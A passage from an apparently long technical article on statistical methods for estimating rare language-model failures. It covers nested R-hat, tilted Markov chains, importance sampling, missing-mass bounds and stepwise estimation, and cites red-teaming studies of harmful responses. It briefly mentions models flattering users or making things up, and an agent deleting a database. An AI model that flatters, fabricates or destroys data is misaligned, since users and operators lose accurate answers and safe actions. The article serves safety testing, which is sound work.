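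Margossian and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that when chains agree under ordinary R-hat, "they may still all be wrong", and that nested R-hat has the same problem. Margossian and Gelman observe that fear of a hidden mode can justify running a sampler forever, and they set aside "dragons in unexplored regions of probability space" to discuss more tractable errors. That is reasonable for someone estimating a recovery time, but someone looking for rare failures is concerned with exactly those unexplored regions.

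With 2,048 chains split into only two superchains, the two can easily agree by chance before they have converged. With 1,024 superchains, each contains just two chains, so the persistent variance is large and the statistic is noisy even after convergence. Margossian and colleagues recommend a compromise of between 8 and 256 superchains.

### Grouping chains that don't share a start

When Margossian and colleagues ran 2,048 chains in the usual way, each from its own starting point, and grouped them afterwards, they found no useful relationship between nested R-hat and the error. Averaging 128 chains with different starting points divides the nonstationary variance by 128 as well. Every group then has nearly the same bias, so the groups agree even if the chains are far from the target.

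A user in the Stan forum thread *Nested R-hat < R-hat regardless of # of chains?!?* nearly made this mistake. With 48 chains of 500 draws each, ordinary R-hat was 1.011, but grouping the chains into four superchains gave a nested R-hat of 1.001. The user hoped to report the lower figure because getting ordinary R-hat below 1.01 would have made the study five to ten times longer. One of nested R-hat's developers replied that the diagnostic is unreliable unless all the chains in a superchain start at the same point. The example code in the thread had a different flaw. It gave every chain the same starting values, so no grouping could have revealed an effect of the starting point.

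The reply also suggested a threshold of √(1 + 1/M), which is 1.04 for 12 chains per superchain. That suits one draw per chain but is lenient for 500 draws per chain. The user's chains each had an effective sample size of about 91, so chance would add only about 0.001 to nB/nW, while a threshold of 1.04 allows 0.083. The chains could therefore pass with nB/nW close to 0.083, nearly all of it caused by their starting points.

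Even when the chains in each superchain share a starting point, the result depends on how the user chooses those points. *Combining longitudinal cohort studies to examine cardiovascular risk factor trajectories* (2025) describes eight superchains of 16 chains, with starting points taken from preliminary fits to eight random samples, each a tenth the size of the data. In a well-behaved problem with one mode, such fits are centred close to the target and spread about three times as widely, which easily satisfies the condition for normal targets. But if the preliminary fits all missed a second mode, all eight superchains would start away from it.

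### Prompts in place of starting points

A similar design is possible for language models, but only by analogy, since a sampled response is already an exact draw and needs no warmup. The starting point is replaced by a prompt, or by a shared opening that the model continues. All the responses to one prompt form a superchain, and each response is a chain with a single draw. Nested R-hat then measures how much the model's behaviour depends on the prompt or opening.

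A high nested R-hat means something different for a language model than for a Markov chain, because a chain's samples should eventually stop depending on its starting point, while a model's responses should depend on the prompt. If nested R-hat for response length is high because some prompts ask for essays and others for a single word, nothing is wrong, and more sampling won't lower it. For a failure label, a high value suggests that some prompts cause more failures than others.

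If a tester samples one prompt 2,048 times and divides the responses into 16 groups, there is no such dependence. On average, nB/nW is about 1/M, whether the model fails in one response in a thousand or in half of them.

Suppose instead that the tester uses 16 different prompts with 128 responses each, and records 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If k failures all come from one prompt, the number of prompts cancels out, and

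nB/nW = 127k/(128 × (128 − k))

One failure gives exactly 1/128, the amount that the threshold allows for chance. The table compares several outcomes with the threshold of 1.00395.

| Failures in 2,048 responses | Nested R-hat | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | undefined | no comparison possible |
| 1 | 1.0039 | below |
| 2, from different prompts | 1.0036 | below |
| 2, from the same prompt | 1.0078 | above |
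| 16, one from each prompt | 1.0000 | below |
| 1,024, with 64 from each prompt | 1.0000 | below |

If the runs contain no failures, nB and nW are both zero. According to its documentation, Stan's nested R-hat function returns NA for constant draws, as its ordinary R-hat function does. A model that responds harmfully to every prompt half the time can get a perfect score, because its behaviour doesn't depend on the prompt.

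A value above the threshold is also weak evidence, because chance alone can produce one. Two failures fall in the same prompt by chance about one time in sixteen. With four failures scattered at random, at least two share a prompt about a third of the time, and two in the same prompt are enough to push the value above the threshold. The exact test described earlier, which shuffles the labels among the prompts, is a better way to check whether failures depend on the prompt.

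Strong dependence is easy to detect if the right prompt is in the set. If the rewording that made Phi-4 fail 19% of the time were one of the 16 prompts and the others were safe, it would produce about 24 failures, and nested R-hat would be about 1.11. But reading those harmful responses would be enough to learn that the failure exists, without computing nested R-hat.

### Sixteen prompts or 2,048

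The greater danger is that no prompt in the set can trigger the failure. If 1% of prompts can trigger it, 16 prompts chosen at random will include none of them 85% of the time. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 128 to a million wouldn't change that. The tester would need 299 prompts to reduce the chance of missing them all to below 5%.

A tester is more likely to see a failure when the same number of responses is spread over more prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 can trigger a failure, and each of those prompts does so in one response out of ten, so that the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A tester who samples 128 responses to each of 16 random prompts sees no failure about 85% of the time, compared with about 13% for one response to each of 2,048 random prompts.

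Spreading a fixed number of responses over more prompts never raises the chance that all the responses are harmless. If a prompt has failure probability q, all M responses to it are harmless with probability (1 − q)ᴹ. If each of the M responses instead goes to a different prompt, the chance that all are harmless is (1 − q̄)ᴹ, where q̄ is the average of q over prompts. The average of (1 − q)ᴹ over prompts is at least as large as this, and the two are equal only if M is 1 or every prompt has the same failure probability.

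The same applies to shared openings. In the earlier example, 1% of responses to a dangerous request began with "Sure", and a tenth of those were harmful. A tester who sampled 16 openings and continued each one 128 times would usually get no responses that began with "Sure". If the tester instead sampled the same total of 2,048 responses separately from the start, about 20 would begin with "Sure".

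Repeated responses to one prompt can also help show whether failures are spread evenly across prompts or concentrated in a few. A model that fails once in a thousand responses to every prompt has the same overall failure rate as one that fails one time in ten on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Single responses to random prompts can't distinguish the two. A tester could therefore try many prompts once each, then sample repeatedly from those that produced a failure to estimate how often each one fails.

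## What happened when R-hat was used on chains that search for rare model outputs?

Markov chains can steer a language model towards unusual responses, which ordinary sampling cannot do. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) tried this on a small model and used R-hat to decide which samples to keep. R-hat flagged samples from chains that disagreed, but some estimates from the samples that passed still changed substantially when the chains ran for more steps. The sampler also misses some responses, and R-hat would usually not detect this.

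### How the sampler reaches rare text

The method needs a score φ(y) for every response y, such as how hard the response is to read. It replaces the model's distribution P(y) with a tilted one:

p_λ(y) = P(y) × e^(−λφ(y)) / Z(λ)

Here λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt, and Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ favours high scores, a positive λ favours low ones, and λ = 0 leaves the model's distribution unchanged.

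Suppose 99% of responses score 5, 0.99% score 10 and 0.01% score 15. A tilt that multiplies the weight by 100 for every five extra points gives the three groups relative weights of 0.99, 0.99 and 1. Each group makes up about a third of the tilted distribution, including the responses that score 15, which originally had a probability of 1 in 10,000.

Z(λ) is infeasible to compute, so the sampler uses a Markov chain:

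1. It starts with an ordinary response from the model.
2. It cuts the response at a random position, keeps the text before the cut, and has the model write the rest again.
3. It compares the new score φ′ with the old score φ, and accepts the new response with probability e^(−λ(φ′ − φ)), or with certainty if that number is above 1.

In the example, the chain always accepts a move from 10 to 15, but accepts a move from 15 to 5 only once in 10,000 attempts. The model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule because the model also generates the proposals. A tester therefore needs only the model's text and a way to make the model continue from a given point, not its weights.

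A chain that started with a strong tilt might take a very long time to find high-scoring text, so Dorman and colleagues increased the tilt gradually, a technique called annealing. They ran the chain for a while at a mild tilt, then used its last response as the starting point for the next tilt.

The last stage uses the tilted samples to estimate probabilities under the original model. With one tilt, we divide each response's share by the factor the tilt gave it, then rescale the shares to sum to 100%. In the example, dividing the three shares by 1, 100 and 10,000 and rescaling them returns 99%, 0.99% and 0.01%. With many tilts, a method called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR) pools all the samples and estimates every Z(λ) together. MBAR works well only if neighbouring tilts produce overlapping samples, and Dorman and colleagues found that theirs did.

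### Eight million stories about a rhinoceros

The model was TinyStories-8M, which has about 8 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. It generated 100 tokens after the prompt "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc".

Dorman and colleagues separately studied two scores, the logarithm of the response's probability and the automated readability index. The index rises with the average number of characters per word and words per sentence. A value of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. The researchers used very difficult text as a harmless stand-in for unwanted behaviour in a model meant for children.

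For each score, ten chains moved through ten tilts towards high values and ten more moved through ten tilts towards low values. Each chain took 40,000 steps at each tilt, for a total of 8 million responses. The researchers discarded the first 10% as warmup and added 200,000 ordinary samples before pooling. For comparison, they drew 4.2 million ordinary samples. The two approaches used about the same number of tokens, roughly 400 million each, because a chain step rewrites only half of a response on average.

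The ordinary samples contained few or no responses with extreme scores. If a kind of response never appears in 4.2 million draws, the rule of three shows only that its probability is below about 1 in 1.4 million. The tilted chains covered the whole range of scores, including readability scores well beyond those in the training data. The pooled estimates reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could measure.

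This is an advantage over ordinary sampling, and would be feasible for larger models. Dorman and colleagues calculate that Google could generate as many tokens in about one second of its worldwide processing for Gemini. But the advantage depends on the chains having converged to the tilted distributions.

### Chains stuck on "rururu"

To check convergence, they calculated the Gelman-Rubin statistic for each tilt and dropped all samples from any tilt with a value of 1.1 or more. Their printed formula is V/W without the square root, so the cut-off corresponds to an R-hat of √1.1, or about 1.05. This is stricter than the traditional 1.1 but looser than 1.01.

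This standard is still lenient because, by Vats and Knudson's approximation, a tilt can pass when each chain's 36,000 retained steps hold only as much information as about ten independent draws.

About 7 million responses remained for the final estimates. Discarding warmup removed 800,000 responses, so the R-hat filter probably removed no more than two or three of the 20 tilts.

The disagreement probably arose because strongly tilted chains got stuck. Dorman and colleagues found that chains pushed hard towards difficult text often settled on highly repetitive responses and stayed there. In one response, the rhinoceros had a friend whose name began "Trurururu" and repeated "ru" more than 50 times. The readability formula rates such text as difficult because it contains very long words. Adding one word of 100 letters to 30 words of four letters raises the index by about 15 points. The model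 also gives these repetitions a fairly high probability once they have begun.

A chain gets stuck on a response when nearly any rewrite would lower the score, because it then rejects almost every rewrite proposed. If ten chains get stuck at different scores, the variance between chains (B) is large and the variance within them (W) is small, so R-hat is high. R-hat was designed to detect this kind of failure.

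But R-hat is calculated from scores, not texts, so stuck chains can also agree. The researchers capped the readability index at 15, partly to stop extreme responses from trapping the chains. If each of the ten chains still got stuck on a different response above the cap, every draw would have a score of 15. B and W would both be zero, and R-hat would be undefined. If the chains occasionally moved below 15 and back at similar rates, R-hat could be close to 1 even though each chain kept returning to its own extreme response.

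Dropping a tilt when the chains disagree is sensible for estimating probabilities, but it could be a mistake when searching for failures. Suppose nine chains sample one kind of response and the tenth finds another kind, whose average score differs from the others' by one within-chain standard deviation. V/W is then about 1.1, so the filter would discard the tenth chain's responses along with everything else sampled at that tilt. A tester should read the responses before discarding them.

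### What the doubled runs showed

Dorman and colleagues tested their estimates by comparing them with estimates from only the first half of each run. Most changed little, but some tail estimates changed by almost as much as their final value, which means the first half gave either almost nothing or nearly twice that value. The researchers concluded that the tail estimates could still change substantially with more steps but were probably of the right order of magnitude.

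Their use of R-hat could not rule out this kind of error, partly because the starting points were not spread out around the target. Every chain began with an ordinary response and moved towards the tail from the same side, so the chains could have similar averages before any of them arrived. Annealing shortens the distance at each stage, but it doesn't put any starting points on the far side.

The change from doubling was often about as large as the uncertainty estimated from differences between chains. Dorman and colleagues therefore recommend longer chains rather than more of them, because more chains reduce only the random error, while longer ones also reduce the error left over from the starting points. Geyer gave similar advice in 1992, and it makes sense here as long as the chains can eventually reach every important kind of response.

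The choice of score also limits what agreement between chains can show. Dorman and colleagues warn that tilting towards a yes/no label is ineffective, because the score can't rise gradually as the text gets closer to a failure. They suggest tilting towards a related quantity with many possible values, such as a count of words that often appear in unsafe text. The chains' agreement would then be about the word count. A dangerous answer in polite, technical language might score low, in which case tilting would not steer the chains towards it.

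### A first token that never changes

In the published pseudocode, the sampler picks a cut position of 1 or higher and keeps every generated token up to and including that position, so it always keeps the first generated token. An appendix to the paper also notes that the first element of a sequence can't change under this rule.

This is harmless for the rhinoceros prompt, which ends in the middle of a word. Almost every response begins by completing "rhinoceros", so changing the first token would gain little. It matters more for a prompt that allows many different openings.

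In an earlier example, 1% of responses to a dangerous request began with "Sure", and only those were harmful. If ten chains start from ordinary responses, the chance that none begins with "Sure" is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If none does, no chain can produce a harmful response, however long it runs and however strongly the tilt favours harm. If the other openings lead to similar scores, the chains will agree and R-hat will be close to 1.

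Longer chains can't solve this problem, but about 300 chains probably would, because each one brings a new first token.

The confidence intervals wouldn't reveal the gap either. Dorman and colleagues calculate them by bootstrapping, which means choosing chains at random from the existing set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the estimate each time. If none of the ten chains contains "Sure", no resampled set will contain it.

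The missing mode can make the pooled estimate less accurate than an estimate from ordinary samples alone. Suppose a tilt multiplies the weight of every response beginning with "Sure" by 99 and leaves other weights unchanged, so that half of the tilted responses should begin with "Sure". A tester pools 200,000 ordinary samples, 2,000 of which begin with "Sure", with 360,000 tilted samples, none of which do. The ordinary samples alone give the correct figure of 1%. The pooled estimate is about 0.006%, because the method treats the absence of "Sure" from the tilted samples as strong evidence that it is rare.

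Comparing the pooled estimates with ordinary samples, as Dorman and colleagues did, would reveal an error this large. But that check works only for responses common enough to appear in the ordinary samples, and the tilted chains are meant to study responses too rare to appear there.

Letting the sampler cut before the first token would allow it to reach every response. Dorman and colleagues explain that changes near the beginning would still be rare, because the sampler seldom cuts there and a rewrite from that point discards nearly all the text that produced the extreme score. In the example with scores of 5, 10 and 15, a chain holding a response that scores 15 would accept about three in 10,000 complete rewrites. With 100 possible cut positions, it would attempt about 400 complete rewrites in 40,000 steps, so it would have about an 11% chance of accepting at least one.

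Dorman and colleagues suggest using models that can rewrite the middle of a text while keeping both ends. They also suggest parallel tempering, in which chains at different tilts run side by side and sometimes swap responses. Swapping could free a chain stuck on repetitive text. It would not solve the problem of the fixed first token, because it only passes existing openings between chains and can't create new ones.

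### Other Markov chains over text

Most other researchers who run Markov chains over text use them to get better responses rather than to estimate rare ones. They have mostly judged convergence by the quality of the results.

Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used the same cut-and-regenerate step in *QUEST* to sample translations in proportion to an automatic quality score. They ran 128 steps per text and tracked the average score, the number of accepted proposals and the number of repeats. The average score rose as the chains ran, which shows that they were moving towards better translations but not whether they had found every good kind. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that a chain can get stuck, and that rewriting only the end of a text slows the chain down once it reaches a good region.

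*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduced a popular version called power sampling. It raises each response's probability to a power α, usually 4, and rescales, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The sampler builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens and takes ten Markov chain steps after adding each block. Unlike the sampler in Dorman and colleagues' pseudocode, it can rewrite a response from the beginning.

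Karan and Du warn that a chain over long texts may need an exponentially large number of steps to converge. They used ten steps because accuracy on a set of mathematics problems stopped improving after that. This is a reasonable way to choose the number of steps for solving such problems, but it doesn't show that the chains converged, because accuracy would also level off if they were stuck.

Later work suggests that chains often get stuck. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) ran a power sampler for 400 steps and plotted the log-probability of the current response. As α increased, the chains moved less and accepted almost only more probable text. They concluded that power samplers don't converge to their target with realistic amounts of computing.

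Talwar and colleagues also tested sequential Monte Carlo, which grows many responses in parallel and periodically replaces the rest with copies of the promising ones. They started with 64 responses, but the effective sample size fell to about eight within 64 tokens. By the end, all 64 responses descended from six distinct beginnings, and their log-probabilities were nearly identical. If a tester had split these responses into random groups, the groups would have agreed because they contained copies of the same few texts.

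Power sampling can also produce repetitive text. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method to competition mathematics with a small Qwen model. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% with standard sampling to 13.1% with power sampling, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, found a fault in earlier implementations of power sampling that would make chains agree on the wrong distribution. When the sampler rewrote the end of a response, it generated no more tokens than the current response contained, so a response could get shorter but never longer.

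The paper gives an example with only two tokens, "a" and an end marker, each with probability 1/2 at every step, and responses of at most two tokens. With α = 2, two-token responses make up a third of the target distribution. The faulty sampler eventually shortens every response to one token and never produces a two-token response again. From then on, it chooses "a" half the time and the end marker half the time. Every chain converges to the same distribution, so as the chains run longer, they agree better and R-hat for the first token approaches 1, even though a third of the target is missing.

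Theodoropoulos and colleagues fixed the fault by letting every rewrite run to the full permitted length. In the two-token example, the corrected sampler's distance from the target falls below 0.01 after ten steps. They also used parallel tempering, which improved accuracy, but they point out that it could not have fixed the shortening fault.

In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to speed up power sampling by concentrating rewrites where the model is most uncertain about the next token. Their method ran up to 12.6 times faster than the standard sampler, with similar or better accuracy in most of their tests.

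Measuring how far each chain has moved can catch a stuck chain even when all the chains agree. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) uses models that fill in missing words, and measures how far the text's meaning has moved from where it started. At a temperature of 0.1, a passage about rabies kept much of its original meaning for thousands of steps. At 0.01, the text barely changed in 10,000 steps. A tester could easily add this measurement to R-hat. It would show when a chain hasn't moved, though a chain that has moved a long way may still have missed a failure mode.

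### R-hat in statistical models of evaluation scores

R-hat also appears in AI evaluation for a different purpose. Researchers sometimes fit a Bayesian model to a language model's test results, for instance to estimate its success rate on several kinds of task. They then use R-hat to check Markov chains that sample possible success rates rather than responses from the language model.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a package developed at the UK AI Security Institute for this kind of analysis. They run four chains and recommend that R-hat be close to 1, ideally 1.00, for every parameter. They also check the effective sample size, plots of the chains, and divergences, which are warnings that the sampler had numerical trouble.

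In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated success rates were 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A good R-hat here supports the calculation of those rates and their uncertainty, but it is not evidence of how Claude would answer a question outside the tests.

Suppose a tester has 4,000 independent responses with no failures and fits a simple Bayesian model in which every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.00075, the same as the rule of three gives. R-hat for the failure rate should be about 1.00 whether none or 400 of the responses were failures. Running the Markov chains for longer would give a more precise value for the upper limit, but lowering the limit would take more responses from the language model.

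Disagreement between chains can also be harmless in these models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models a language model's choices as a mixture of several preference rankings. Two chains can find the same rankings but number them differently, so ranking 1 in one chain is ranking 2 in the other. R-hat would then be high even though only the numbering differs. The researchers match up the rankings after sampling and accept a fit only if R-hat is below 1.01, the effective sample size is at least 100 and there are no divergences.

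Such models are still uncommon in AI evaluation, according to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the HiBayES package and encourages others to adopt it. As these models become more common, more evaluation reports will include an R-hat of 1.00, and readers will need to check whether it refers to the language model's responses or to the statistical analysis of its scores.

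## What can bound or estimate the probability of a failure that has not been seen?

Finding no failures in 4,000 draws still allows a failure probability of up to 0.00075, and no other statistic of the same draws can lower that limit for every possible model. To learn more, a tester needs more draws or a different kind of information, such as the variety of responses, the model's own probabilities, a score that rises before a failure occurs, or results from many prompts. Each of these requires an assumption, and if it is wrong, repeated runs often share the error and still agree.

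### Missing mass

Suppose a tester sorts 4,000 independent responses to one prompt into kinds. Four common kinds account for 3,990 of them, two other kinds appear twice each, and six kinds appear only once. The total probability of all the kinds that have not appeared is called the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of responses. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Here the estimate is 6/4,000, or 0.0015, so about one new response in 670 should be of a kind the tester has never seen.

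The estimate works because any draw can stand in for the next one. If the tester sets one response aside, its kind is missing from the other 3,999 exactly when that kind appears once in the full sample. This is true of six of the 4,000 responses. The algebra gives the same answer:

1. If kind k has probability p_k, the chance that it appears exactly once in n draws is n × p_k × (1 − p_k)ⁿ⁻¹.
2. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate, which is the sum of p_k × (1 − p_k)ⁿ⁻¹.
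3. The chance that kind k is absent from n − 1 draws is (1 − p_k)ⁿ⁻¹, so the same sum is the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws.

One more draw can only reduce the missing mass, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by less than 1/n.

To turn the estimate into a bound, the tester can split the sample in half and count how many of the second 2,000 responses are of a kind not seen in the first 2,000. If there are four, the 95% upper limit on the missing mass after the first half is about 9.15/2,000, or 0.0046. The same limit applies after all 4,000 responses, because drawing more responses can't increase the missing mass.

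An unseen failure mode is part of the missing mass, as long as the sorting doesn't put harmful and harmless responses in the same kind. A limit on the missing mass is therefore also a limit on the total probability of all unseen failure modes. But the missing 0.15% could be harmless responses, such as refusals in verse, or severe failures, such as working instructions for a weapon, and the calculation can't distinguish them because it uses only counts.

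If a reliable judge has found all 4,000 responses harmless, the rule of three gives a smaller upper limit, 0.00075. The missing mass is more useful when nobody has defined the failure in advance, because it includes kinds of response that the judge wasn't told to look for. The estimate depends on how finely the tester sorts responses into kinds. If every distinct text counts as its own kind, almost every response appears only once and the estimate is close to 1. If there are only two kinds, "refusal" and "anything else", the estimate will usually be zero.

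Repeated runs can also agree on an estimate of zero. If a model has one common kind of response and one failure mode with probability 1 in 100,000, four runs of 4,000 draws each will contain no failures 85% of the time, and all four estimates will be zero. The error is small in that case because the draws are independent, but it can be very large for Markov chains. If four chains never leave the opening "No, sorry" in the earlier example, no opening appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though the chains have missed half of the probability.

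### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws n responses from an altered model, Q, that fails more often than the original model, P. The estimate of the failure probability is

p̂ = (1/n) × the sum of P(y)/Q(y) over the draws y that are failures

The altered model produces a failing response y with probability Q(y), and each one counts as P(y)/Q(y) of a failure, so y contributes P(y) on average. These contributions sum to p over all failing responses, so the estimate is correct on average. For example, a failing response with probability 0.01 under the altered model and 0.00001 under the original counts as a thousandth of a failure.

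The tester must be able to calculate the probability of a response under both models, and the altered model must give a nonzero probability to every failure the original can produce. Angell and colleagues' method also requires the original model's weights to build the altered version, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial systems.

They tested importance sampling on the 313 harmful requests that already had 10,000 ordinary responses each. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 draws of the altered model agreed with those from ordinary sampling. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made things up in response to leading questions, using about 5% as many draws as ordinary sampling. The advantage was largest for the rarest behaviour. Overall, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1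 in 10,000.

The comparison on harmful requests left out every request that had produced no failure in 10,000 ordinary draws, which was about four in five requests for Olmo-3-7B. Testers most need an estimate for these requests, and the method still gives one. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, it estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful response at 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by drawing ordinary responses.

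An altered model can also favour the wrong failures. Suppose a model has two failure modes, A and B, with a total probability of 0.001, and the altered model produces A half the time but hardly ever produces B.

| Failure mode | Probability under the original model | Probability under the altered model | What each draw counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 of a failure |
| B | 0.0009 | 0.00001 | 90 failures |

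In a run of 1,000 draws, about 500 are of type A, and there is a 99% chance that none is of type B. If none is, the estimate is about 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or 0.0001, with a standard error of only 3%. There is a 96% chance that four runs will all miss B. In that case, their estimates will agree closely and R-hat for the failure label will be near 1, but all four estimates will be ten times too low. If a run does include one draw of type B, its estimate jumps to about 0.09, which is 90 times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but a tester who makes only four will almost certainly not get that average. Four thousand ordinary draws from the original model would have had a 97% chance of including a type B failure.

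A simple safeguard is to take half of the responses from the original model. No draw can then count as more than two failures, and 4,000 draws miss B only 16% of the time. Angell and colleagues instead blend the two models at every token. This gives every possible response some probability, but the guaranteed minimum shrinks as responses get longer. If the original model has half the weight in the blend, a 20-token response keeps at least 0.5²⁰, or about a millionth, of its original probability. They limit this loss by letting the original model finish each response on its own.

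### Reaching a rare event in stages

Stepwise methods divide one very unlikely event into several moderately unlikely ones. If a tenth of responses pass a first threshold on some score, a tenth of those pass a second, and a tenth of those are failures, the failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest number of draws.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this idea to prompts. Their method, RareTrap, needs only a model's responses:

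1. It draws 1,000 prompts from a fixed distribution and scores the response to each.
2. It sets a threshold that the highest-scoring tenth pass, and keeps those 100 prompts.
3. It runs a short Markov chain from each of the 100, making small changes and rejecting any that bring the score below the threshold, until it again has 1,000 prompts.
4. It repeats the last two steps until enough responses reach the final threshold, then counts them.

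One test measured how much Qwen3-14B repeated itself, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.99 as the final threshold. RareTrap moved through thresholds of 0.382, 0.566 and 0.646, and about 410 of the last 1,000 responses reached 0.99. The estimate was therefore 0.1³ × 0.41, or 0.00041. It used 3,700 responses in total. Direct sampling of the same number would have found one or two failures.

Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models for repetition or excessive length, using 200 to 3,700 responses per estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens for about one prompt in 3,000. They checked RareTrap against direct sampling in four cases, and in each case the average of five RareTrap runs fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling. They didn't check the method on rarer events.

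The estimates also depend heavily on where the prompts come from. RareTrap uses a second language model to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, and replacing that model changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as failure rates for real users.

Weighted ensemble sampling works on the responses to a single prompt. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to sort the partial texts into groups by how likely they seem to lead to a failure. They then give each group the same number of continuations and adjust their weights to compensate.

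For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 partial responses look more likely than the rest to end in failure, and that together they carry 1% of the total weight. If the method copies them until there are 500, each copy carries 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If five copies end in failure and nothing else does, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or 0.0001. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the partial responses are sorted. The sorting affects only how much the estimate varies.

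Estimates can vary a great deal between runs. For one story prompt, TinyStories-33M produced toxic text about 1.24 times in 100,000, based on 13 failures in just over a million ordinary draws. The best ways of sorting the texts used the model's internal activity early in the text and a toxicity score later on. With 14,336 draws per run, their average estimates were within 5% of this reference value. But the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability itself, and the efficiency gain over ordinary sampling was only about twofold at best. Sorting the texts at random gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs, so four such runs would all have agreed on zero about 69% of the time.

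The same study found a real case of samplers that favour the wrong failures. Using the rhinoceros prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for failure from 5 to 3, which raised the true probability of failure from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. They then estimated the new probability from their existing samples. The best weighted ensemble estimates were within about 2% of the true value. Two samplers tuned to the original definition, one of them the method of Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low because they had concentrated on the most toxic stories.

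### When stepwise runs agree on the wrong answer

A stepwise method can reach a failure in small steps only if the score rises early along the way. Suppose failures have a total probability of 0.0001. A tenth of that comes from prompts whose neighbours already score highly, and the rest from isolated prompts whose neighbours get ordinary scores. A chain can't reach an isolated prompt in small steps, because the thresholds rule out everything around it. Each run finds one only if it happens to be among the first 1,000 draws. Four runs will all miss every isolated prompt 70% of the time and then agree on a failure probability of about 0.00001, a tenth of the true value.

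Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, measured how misleading such agreement can be. They estimated the probability that a random input makes a particular token the most likely next token in models with one to four layers. They used 4.3 billion inputs to determine the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Their stepwise method searches over the model's internal activations instead of over text. The score is the difference between the model's output for the chosen token and its highest output for any other token.

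They repeated the estimate five times for each of 264 tokens. The runs agreed closely, with a typical standard deviation of at most 26%, but the errors differed between tokens by factors ranging from about 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the inputs. Differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the variation in the errors. Nearly all of the error was therefore shared by all five runs on the same token, so comparing the runs could not detect it.

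The usual checks on the Markov chains also found no problem. The chains accepted about the intended share of proposals, and scores became nearly unrelated within tens of steps, in stages of 900 steps each. The chains had converged, but to the wrong target, probably because of the assumed distribution of activations. For one difficult type of input, Parulekar and Liu tried several assumptions on 12 tokens. With a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. That number fell to one with their default distribution, which has heavier tails, and to zero with still heavier tails.

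The "proper evaluation" in the title means how an estimate is scored against the truth. A proper scoring rule gives the best average score to people who report their honest best estimate. Some common rules give an infinite penalty when the estimate is zero, so Parulekar and Liu designed one that stays finite and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. When both errors were penalised about equally, their method clearly beat the best earlier one on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised more, the earlier method won on all three because it tends to overestimate. This second result matters more to testers who are worried about false assurance. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a tool for estimating risk, not for certifying safety.

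### Failures with no warning signs

A stepwise method can't work its way toward rare failures if its only score is a yes/no failure label. Suppose a failure scores 1, every other response scores 0, and p is 1 in 100,000. There is about a 99% chance that the first 1,000 responses will all score 0. In that case there is no highest-scoring tenth to keep, and a threshold of 0 keeps every response, so the second stage repeats the first. This continues until the method happens to draw a failure, which takes 100,000 draws on average, the same as with ordinary sampling. The tilted Markov chains described earlier have the same problem.

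The remedy suggested for those chains is a substitute score with intermediate values. It can fail for an agent that behaves normally until the moment it deletes a database, because the text before the deletion may not raise the score.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Forecasting relies on some queries being much more likely than others to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the failure probability of each query in an evaluation set, looks at how the highest probabilities grow as the set gets larger, and extends that trend to the number of queries expected in deployment.

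The trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, the failure probability p of the worst of n queries should roughly satisfy

−log(−log p) = c + d × log n

Jones and colleagues find c and d by fitting a straight line to the ten queries with the highest failure probabilities, then use that line to make their forecasts. For example, if the worst query in a hundred has p = 1 in a million and the worst in a thousand has p = 1 in 10,000, then each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of p by two thirds.

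| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
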